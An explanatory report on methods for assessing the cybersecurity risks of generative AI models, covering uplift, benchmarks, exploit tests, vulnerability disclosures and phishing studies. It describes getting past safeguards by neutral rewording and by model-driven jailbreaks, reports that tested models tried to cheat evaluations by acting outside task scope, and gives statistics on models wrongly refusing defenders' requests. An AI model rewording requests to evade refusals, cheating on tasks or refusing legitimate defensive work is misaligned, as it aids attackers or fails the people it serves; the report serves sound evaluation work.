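# How the cybersecurity risks of generative AI models are assessed, and what the methods can and cannot show

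## What a cyber risk assessment of an AI model measures

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, computer code, images or sound on request. A model that can find a mistake in a program and suggest a repair can also help someone break into computers that run the program. A cyber risk assessment estimates how much a given model adds to that danger. It covers offensive cyber use, which means using a model to help break into computer systems, damage them or deceive their users, without permission. AI developers carry out these assessments before they release a model. Academic groups, security companies and government bodies also carry them out. One such government body is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models.

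Most assessments end in a score, such as the share of hacking exercises the model solved. The score measures something narrower than danger, though readers easily confuse the two. Understanding why requires a rough picture of how attacks work and who carries them out.

### The stages of an attack

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages. In the survey stage, attackers learn about the target, such as what its staff post online and what software its machines run. In the delivery stage, they get into a position to use a weakness, for example by emailing an employee a malicious attachment. In the breach stage, they exploit a vulnerability (a flaw in software that an attacker could use) or a person's mistake to gain access they should not have. The last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", often has two parts in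 a company network. The intruder first explores, takes over more accounts and machines, and tries to stay unnoticed, and then does the harm, such as stealing data, diverting a payment or wiping computers.

Other models divide the attack sequence into more stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which separates, for instance, preparing malicious software from delivering it.

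An attacker normally has to get through every stage of an attack. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that makes one step certain to succeed doubles that rate, but only to about 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and knowledge, and argue that the main risk from AI comes from making those stages quick and easy. They also found that evaluations at the time gave much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities and little to reconnaissance or to staying hidden after a break-in.

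### Who attacks

The NCSC's list of attackers includes criminals seeking money, foreign intelligence services and industrial competitors, people who hack for enjoyment, political activists, and employees who misuse their access. Many attackers use commodity tools, which anyone can download and which scan for publicly known flaws. Others have the money and specialists to build bespoke tools that exploit flaws nobody else has discovered. Some attack anyone who is vulnerable, while others spend months preparing to enter one organisation.

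Researchers often place attackers on a scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, uses five levels of "operational capacity" taken from an earlier RAND report. The scale runs from opportunistic criminals seeking money to state operations with very large resources, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the earlier report by one of its partners, the security company Irregular.

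The same model can help attackers in different ways, depending on their skill. A beginner may gain a new ability, while a state agency that already employs people with that ability may gain mostly speed. Rodriguez and colleagues call these effects capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Neither effect gives an attacker a motive. According to the NCSC, a successful attack requires capability, motivation and an opportunity created by the victim's weaknesses. A test of a model mainly measures capability.

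### Four questions that a single score cannot answer

Discussions of AI and hacking tend to run together four questions:

1. Can the model do the task?
2. Does it help a person do the task?
3. Do attackers use it?
4. Does more harm result?

Capability means what a model can do in a test, under stated conditions. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the field, Siddik (2026) defines "cyber-capable" this way, by the offensive tasks a model can perform once it has tools. The definition leaves out intent, deployment and harm. Siddik adds that the standard test sets, taken together, do not give an estimate of real-world risk.

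Assessments of whether the model helps a person measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the tools already available. If a search engine and a free scanning program would have helped the attacker just as much, there is no uplift, however impressive the model's answers are. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents a formal risk model, expresses the gain as the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it. This ratio is 1.5 for both a rise from 10% to 15% and a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, so it needs to be reported with the starting figure.

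Whether attackers use a model depends on more than how useful it is. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, name four things that draw attackers to a technology: lower costs, the chance to hit many targets at once, ease of use, and a better prospect of slipping past defences. Judging harm requires an estimate of the threat level, which is how likely and how harmful real attacks are, given who would attempt them and what defences they would meet. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that risk analysis in other fields has always had separate steps for identifying a hazard, estimating its frequency and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, but does not measure its consequences.

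A model can do one task in an attack well without making the whole attack much easier. In phishing, for example, attackers send messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. Language models write such messages fluently, which probably saves the sender some time. But a phishing campaign also needs web addresses, fake sites, lists of recipients and a way to turn stolen passwords into money. If a campaign takes forty hours of work, two of which are spent writing the messages, a model that eliminated the writing time would cut the total by 5%.

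Early phishing figures fit this picture. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count fell suddenly that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of a provider of free web addresses. If losing free addresses hurts phishers that much, the quality of their writing was probably not their main constraint. Fluency may even be the wrong thing to test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

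The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes a rise in phishing and deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people) between 2024 and 2025, and rates it "very likely" that AI contributed. Several sources had by then documented attackers using AI for such deception. Theft of data and passwords also rose, but the report judges AI's contribution there to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. It also warns that an increase in recorded attacks may come from better detection, so even a clear rise after a model's release does not settle whether the model caused harm.

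### What changes a result

Two tests of a model can give very different scores, sometimes because the developer updated the model between tests without changing its name. In April 2026 AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed one range but not the other. AISI later received a newer version under the same name, which completed both.

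Assessment results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model with a poor scaffold may forget what it has already tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to bring out greater cyber abilities in some models than testing before release had shown.

Evaluators also usually limit how long a model may work, often by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed 30 commands per challenge in early 2025. A year later, AISI was allowing 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular from March 2026, found that for about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million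 tokens. The limit can have a large effect on headline figures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the tasks that leading models complete four times out of five, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

The right budget depends on the attacker in question. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, suggest reading results at high budgets as evidence about well-resourced attackers and results at low budgets as evidence about everyone else. Low prices make this distinction somewhat less clear. In the March study, an attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Failed attempts also cost money, so a task that the model solves one time in twenty would cost around $200 per success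 at the average price, which many petty criminals could afford.

A model's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A failed attempt in a test only uses up tokens, but in a real network it may alert the defenders. Results also depend on whether the tester tells the model that an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge outside security, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised the score by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it was not.

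Finally, the tester must decide what to do about safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. AISI can have the developers' filters switched off. In an August 2026 account of one evaluation, it stressed that the public does not get these models with that combination of disabled filters and open internet access. Such results show what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. A test with safeguards on is closer to an ordinary user's experience, but the outcome depends heavily on which requests the tester makes. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, complied with 13% of an older set of bluntly criminal requests and 99% of their own hundred, which asked for single technical steps in neutral words, as a system administrator might. The 13% figure measured how well the model recognised obviously criminal requests,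 and gave little assurance about less obvious ones.

### Why a score can be too low and still overstate the risk

If a model's success rate is still rising with its token budget when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do under those conditions, and it would do more with more tokens. For example, one of the ranges in AISI's April 2026 evaluation, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and its progress had not levelled off at that limit.

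Yet the network was an easy target. It had no human defenders and lacked much of the defensive software that companies commonly run, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but that the test did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The score would have been higher with a larger budget and might have been lower against a staffed security team, and there is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

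Transfer is how far a result holds outside the test that produced it. It can fail even between two tests of the same type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% in a high-school-level hacking competition but solved no challenges in a professional one. It also notes that success at analysing a program's source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

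Treating a score as a lower bound also assumes that the successes are genuine. The test's answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found a way around the task. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat by acting outside the scope of the task. If evaluators miss this, the score overstates capability as well as risk.

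### Which method answers which question

The methods in the following sections differ mainly in which of the four questions they can reach.

- Code analysis, in which models search software for vulnerabilities, tests whether a model can do the task.
- Ratings of malicious content test whether a model can produce harmful material and, with safeguards on, whether it will.
- Simulated phishing tests whether a model can write messages that work on real recipients, and a comparison with messages written by people gives some evidence on whether it would help an attacker.
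- Trials in which people attack with and without AI measure whether the model helps a person.
- Hacking puzzles and simulated networks test whether a model can do the task, usually with no human helping.
- Criminals' own records, such as their forum posts, show whether attackers use AI and what for.
- Literature reviews can bear on all four questions, but only as far as the studies they collect have asked them.

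None of these methods directly measures whether a model leads to more harm. To judge that, analysts have to combine the results with evidence about attackers and defences, and some build formal risk models to do so.

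## Code analysis: finding flaws in software

People use "code analysis" to mean three different tests. In the first, a model writes code and researchers check it for vulnerabilities. In the second, the model looks for vulnerabilities in a program that someone else wrote. In the third, called exploit development, the model gets a known vulnerability and has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it.

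Each test relates to a different risk. The risk from insecure generated code comes mostly from careless developers, who might ask a model for a login page, paste in the answer and unintentionally ship a flaw. Vulnerability search matters to attackers who want flaws that nobody else knows about, and equally to defenders who want to fix them first. Exploit development matters most after a flaw is announced but before everyone has installed the fix, because an attacker who can write exploits quickly has many vulnerable targets then.

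### Checking the code that models write

CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta, includes a check of generated code. Siddik lists more than 2,000 prompts in its first version. The model completes a half-written file or writes a piece of code to order, and an automatic checker scans the result for patterns known to be unsafe, such as copying text into memory without checking that it fits. The score is the share of answers with or without such a pattern. (CyberSecEval also tests whether models comply with harmful requests, which is a separate matter.)

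A rule-based checker takes few resources to run and gives the same result each time it checks the same code, but it detects only the patterns its rules describe. It can miss a flaw that arises from how two files interact, and it can flag code that is harmless in context.

Code that passes an automatic test may still be unsafe. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study from the password-manager company 1Password, tested whether two leading models of 2026 could repair six serious vulnerabilities in real software. A repair succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few repairs met this standard. The models often closed some routes of attack and left others open, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose complicated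 flaws, and some of their prompts deliberately gave the model incomplete or wrong information, so the failure rate for everyday code may well be lower.

A poor result on such a test means that more vulnerabilities will probably end up in software. It gives little information about offensive use, because a model that writes sloppy code may be much less help to an attacker than one that writes excellent code.

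### Planted vulnerabilities

To measure how well a model finds vulnerabilities, testers need to know which ones the code contains. The simplest solution is to write a program and plant vulnerabilities in it. The testers can then calculate the share of them that the model found.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine vulnerabilities, each of a different type, in a program of about 550 lines across five files. One was a password written directly into the source code. Several others were memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. They also added decoys, functions that programmers often misuse but that this program used correctly, to catch tools that merely search for suspicious names.

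The model was LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, from Liquid AI. It has 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, which makes it tiny by current standards. Seven copies ran in a pipeline that also contained a lot of conventional security software. The pipeline first examined the source code using pattern-matching rules and copies of the model with different roles. A further step corrected the labels for the types of flaw. The pipeline then ran the program many times on unusual inputs, a technique called fuzzing, with a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. The researchers had written the starting inputs by hand, and the model generated variations on them.

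The whole pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Riegler and colleagues then switched off the handwritten inputs, the pattern rules and the label correction, and ran the same model on the same program. The model scored 0 of 9 under crash verification, which counts a flaw if an input from the model triggers it and makes the program crash. It scored 2 of 9 under citation verification, which counts a flaw if the model names the source line containing it.

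A crash is strong evidence that a flaw is real, though it does not show that an attacker could do anything worse than stop the program. Naming the flawed line is easier than causing a crash, and a lucky guess counts as a hit. The model cited six lines to get its two hits, and gave the right type of flaw for only one of those hits. Crash verification misses flaws that do not cause crashes, such as a password stored in source code, so even a perfect model could not have scored 9 of 9 that way.

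None of these numbers is very firm. Riegler and colleagues report that the same configuration could find none of the flaws by source line in one run and four in another. They had also developed the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws, so the last version would be expected to find most of them. An earlier version scored 100% because it read the answers in source code comments. After the researchers removed the comments and tightened the scoring, a five-copy version found eight. They accept that the 9 of 9 is nearly worthless as an estimate of how the pipeline would perform elsewhere, and base their argument on the gap between the two runs.

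### Does the credit belong to the model or the system?

Riegler and colleagues conclude that tests of offensive capability count what the surrounding system does as the model's work, and that these tests overstate harm. The evidence is much stronger for one conclusion than for the other.

The results show convincingly which parts of the pipeline found the flaws, though only for this model and this program. Handwritten inputs and pattern rules found seven of the nine flaws, and specialised searches of the source code found the other two. The model was credited only with finding the password, which one of those searches had already located. The pipeline would therefore probably have done about as well without a language model, and someone who already had the handwritten parts would get almost no uplift from adding it. A report that credited the 1.2-billion-parameter model with finding every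 flaw would badly mislead its readers.

Riegler and colleagues tested only one size of model, so it is harder to say how far this extends to larger ones. They cite separate work on a system called AgentFlow, which found that the same model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. However, those tasks did not test whether the model could find vulnerabilities.

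Other evidence suggests that the choice of model also matters a lot. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not say which scaffold was used in either case, so some of the increase may have come from better tools or more effort. The same uncertainty applies to scores on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of its vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, but scaffolds also improved over that period.

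Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputed Anthropic's account of its own model, flatly denying that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Settling the matter would require testing several models in each of several scaffolds, on software that none of the scaffold builders had tuned for. Riegler and colleagues tested two such combinations of model and scaffold. They claim only that a score should come with a description of both the model and the system, not that the system matters more.

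Their claim about overstated harm rests on a different experiment, which didn't involve searching code. Copies of the same small model made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They requested explosives instructions, a phishing email and help with breaking into a computer. GPT-4o judged Claude's answers and rated 40% of the attempts successful. One of the researchers read those answers and found nothing usable. GPT-4o had often counted neatly structured refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o's answers, which Claude judged, the success rate fell much less, from 60.9% to 45.8%.

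That is good evidence that an automatic judge can overstate harm, and much more for one model than for another. The rate of zero for Claude is less certain, because one person made the judgements in a single pass and did not record them individually, and three automatic graders using a published scale gave Claude a rate between 1.9% and 11.6%. All three still gave GPT-4o a clearly higher rate.

The planted-flaw test did not measure harm, so it cannot show that such tests overstate it. A test on 550 lines with known flaws could easily make a system look more dangerous than it is. It could also understate what the model would do in a better scaffold, as Riegler and colleagues acknowledge. Their data do not show which error is larger.

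The question of credit has already affected policy. Riegler and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, essentially by asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards. Much of the argument was about uplift, meaning how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do, and there was no agreed way to measure it.

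### Flaws in real software

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a large piece of real software contains, so researchers can't calculate what share of them a model found. They can instead measure how many of the model's reports are correct.

Anthropic publishes a running record of such reports. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can search their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after each program. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

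| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Not every reported finding went through every stage in the table. Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers without an outside review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings.

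The dashboard comes with a public ledger that lists each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has been auditing it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his November count of 217 findings marked fixed, another 4,866 reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported. The remaining entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

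VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The fix rate among reported flaws is therefore about 4% on VulnCheck's count and 12% on Anthropic's.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic's total of candidates grew by nearly 12,000 in the two months after early September, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by about 200 in the same two months, from the 421 that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September.

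Most of the reported flaws remain unpatched, but this is weak evidence about the model. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. VulnCheck also divides the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate below 1%, but most of those candidates have not been reported to maintainers. The backlog is better evidence of a problem for defenders, because if attackers get similar models, they may find the same flaws before they are fixed.

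There is some evidence that others find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck therefore seems to be mistaken in citing the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as further evidence.

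#### False positives and severity

A false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist. According to Anthropic's dashboard, 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were valid. The firms reviewed only 6,376 findings, about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to the candidates that look most serious, so the valid share among the rest may be higher or lower. Findings also count as valid if somebody had already reported the bug, or if a maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, the affected code rarely runs.

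In autumn 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, signed up for Anthropic's scanning service, which leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. They received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, reports that the team accepted 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

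Of the scanner's reports, 91% identified something to fix, but 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A published false-positive rate means little without knowing who decided which reports were false and by what standard.

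Severity ratings have the same weakness. They sort flaws by how much damage an attacker could do, usually from low to critical, and they depend on judgements about how people use the software. Garrity compared ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers had confirmed the rating for 62.4% of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Outside firms did most of these reviews and Anthropic did a few. The scanner that examined curl, however, rated 44 of its 45 findings low. An evaluation that counts "critical vulnerabilities found" and lets the model assign the ratings will tend to overstate the number, by an amount that varies from project to project.

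#### Why a flaw is not yet an attack

An attacker who has a confirmed, severe vulnerability still has work to do. The flawed code has to be reachable from outside, which it often is not. The attacker also needs an exploit that works against the version the victim runs, with the protections on the victim's machine switched on. The attacker then has to carry out the remaining stages of the attack inside the victim's network.

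VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attacks using two of them. That low number is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic disclosed the flaws so that maintainers could repair them. An attacker with a similar model would keep the flaws it found secret and pick the most useful ones.

Much of the record is also hidden from outsiders. Until Anthropic publishes the details of a finding, the ledger shows little more than a digital fingerprint of it. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the details, but not to judge whether the finding is any good. Delaying publication is normal practice because the details would help attackers, but Schneier objected in June that the company was in effect asking people to trust it. Cornelißen points out that the ledger also omits the flaws that Glasswing's partners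 find and repair in their own products.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Exploit-development tests cover some of the steps between finding a flaw and carrying out an attack. The tester supplies the vulnerability, and the model has to exploit it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did badly at this in 2025. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a private set of 12 challenges, most of which required the model to run its own code on another machine. Four open-weight models had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge. Each model solved one or two of the easy challenges and none of the others. Meta gave the models only basic tools, which it notes may have understated what they could do.

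Newer tests are larger and use real software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the model is given an input that triggers a vulnerability and must turn it into a working exploit. Siddik reports that Mythos Preview completed 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120 (13%). ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, all involving recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks.

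In July 2026 the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32%. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

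Kimi K3's 32% reflects partial progress, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. According to TechInformed, ExploitBench gives credit for 16 levels of progress, from reaching the vulnerable code up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached the top level on 0 of 41 tasks. The leading models, which scored 76.2%, reached it on 20 of 41 on average.

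Whether to count partial exploits depends on the attacker. A specialist might save days of work by starting from a partial exploit and finishing it by hand. For a beginner, the relevant figure is the number of full successes, because a beginner would not know how to finish a partial one.

Zero successes in 41 tasks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, if the tasks are treated as independent samples. V8 is a hard target that Google has spent years defending. Kimi K3 might do much better against a neglected program with few protections, and it completed AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary, and they ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model.

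The comparison with the US models also needs adjusting before it is used to judge risk, because AISI and CAISI tested those models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The US models were far more capable in the test, but an ordinary attacker would have had to get past those safeguards to use them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days of the assessment.

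## Generated malicious content: whether models produce it and how it is rated

Besides exploits, attackers need phishing emails and malware, which is software built to do harm. Researchers test whether a model will produce these by asking it for them and judging the answers without using them on anyone. They can measure how often the model complies, how convincing or complete the material looks to raters, or whether generated code works in an isolated laboratory. These measures often give different results, since a model may comply with every request and still write malware that does not run.

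### How often models comply

Meta's CyberSecEval, described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), also tests whether models comply with requests for help with cyberattacks. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments, which the researchers combined into requests, and a model then reworded the requests to make them more varied. The final set had 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories of attack technique. A separate model judged whether each answer would help an attacker. The seven models tested, from Meta and OpenAI, complied with 53% of requests on average, and those that were better at coding complied more often.

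In the researchers' own check, 94% of the answers the judge marked as helpful to an attacker really were, and it identified 84% of all the helpful answers. If those rates held throughout, its misses outnumbered its false positives, and the true compliance rate was nearer 59%.

A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing everything. Many of the requests could also be legitimate, such as those from network administrators who scan their own networks. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) therefore added a false refusal rate, the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that a model refuses. Several models refused less than 15% of these requests, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

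Refusals of this type affect real defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised network defence competition, in which models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. A refusal rate therefore partly measures how a model responds to particular words. This helps explain why GPT-4's compliance differed so widely between blunt and neutral requests in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's tests, described earlier. Its compliance rate on a sample from CyberSecEval 2 was between the two, at 45%.

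The effect of a filter also depends on the requests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) found that Meta's Llama 3 models often complied with requests for help with attacks, and that adding a separate filter, LlamaGuard 3, reduced the risk substantially. But in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), a version of that filter flagged none of 1,750 requests for phishing emails. It flagged 92.7% once it had a description of the attack to look for. The 92.7% covers only malicious requests, so it does not show how many ordinary email requests the filter would also have blocked.

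Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests and concluded that refusal rates from different sets are not comparable. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 requests and cover different types of malware. Some contain direct requests for a program, while others spread the request over several turns of conversation. None of the thirteen includes a standard statistic for how well graders agreed on what counted as a refusal.

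Some sets also mix requests for working code with requests for knowledge, such as an explanation of how ransomware spreads. If one model refuses only the code requests and another refuses only the knowledge requests, both have a refusal rate of 50% on an evenly mixed set, although the second is much more useful to someone who cannot program. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five models sorted 6,675 requests from eight sets, classifying 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. At least four of the five agreed on 95% of the requests, which suggests the distinction is fairly clear, though models can share the same mistakes.

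In unpublished tests that Young and Moody mention in their review, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

Compliance rates also include wrong answers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models, which complied with 90% to 99% of neutrally worded requests, but only 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. The automatic grading looked mostly for expected phrases, so it may have marked some good answers as wrong.

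### Whether readers find the messages convincing

*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023), the first large demonstration of generated spear phishing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write emails tailored to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, with personal details from their Wikipedia pages. Hazell considered the emails realistic but admitted that parts were exaggerated or contrived. The paper did not measure how convincing they were, since Hazell sent none of them and did not run a rating study. Its finding on price is firmer, with each email costing under a cent to generate with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4.

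In a study reported in May 2026, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had five models write 17,916 spear-phishing emails based on posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. They sent none of the emails because they thought testing them on their targets would raise substantial ethical concerns. Instead, they recruited 70 adults in the US to rate a small selection.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. Each participant in one group read three model-written phishing emails, while each participant in the other read three real ones from an archive run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Everyone also read two harmless emails from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Each group's phishing emails came from a pool of 35, and three people rated each one. Participants rated how suspicious each email was from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"),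 and used the same scale for eight other qualities, such as personalisation and the credibility of the sender. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about AI.

| Phishing emails shown | Suspicion of phishing emails | Suspicion of harmless emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| From the archive | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

Participants found the model-written emails much less suspicious than the archived ones (2.75 versus 4.44), and on average slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones. The gap between the model-written and archived emails is too large to put down to chance. The model-written emails also got higher ratings for all eight other qualities.

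#### The choice of comparison

Much of that gap may come from the emails the researchers chose for comparison. The archive collects emails that someone has reported as phishing, so it leaves out the ones that nobody noticed. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had models pick out the spear phishing from 6,000 archived emails, which left 3,937. When model judges rated these for personalisation, only 8.6% passed, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails from the five models. The study therefore mostly compared tailored emails with generic ones. A criminal who had read the same Instagram posts might also have written emails that outperformed the archived ones. The researchers attribute the models' advantage mainly to the social media material rather than to fluent writing.

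Participants were fairly wary even of the harmless emails, which scored around 3, the middle of the scale, perhaps because old office emails between strangers look odd out of context. This wariness also weakens the finding that phishing emails seemed less suspicious than real ones.

The participants were also not the people the emails were written for. They saw screenshots without links or personal identifiers and could not check whether the details were true. A real target might trust an email that mentions their recent trip, but might also notice errors, because the emails typically used only one or two details from the target's posts and invented most of the other names. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so the ratings are a poor guide to how many targets would have clicked.

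The researchers also had model judges rate all 17,916 emails, answering yes or no for each of the eight qualities. On 150 emails, the judges' majority answers matched those of two human annotators for 97.75% of the labels. This is good evidence that the models apply the rating guide much as people do, but it doesn't show that highly rated emails get more clicks.

#### Asking the targets themselves

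In *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 US workers about their jobs. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the answers to write eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the workplace. Higher levels added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. Participants rated how convincing each of the emails written for them was, from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

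The average rating rose from 56.6 at the lowest level to 64.3 at the highest, and the share of responses that chose to open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest in the share choosing the link. About a third of participants' comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person objected to an email about lesson plans because their job did not involve any.

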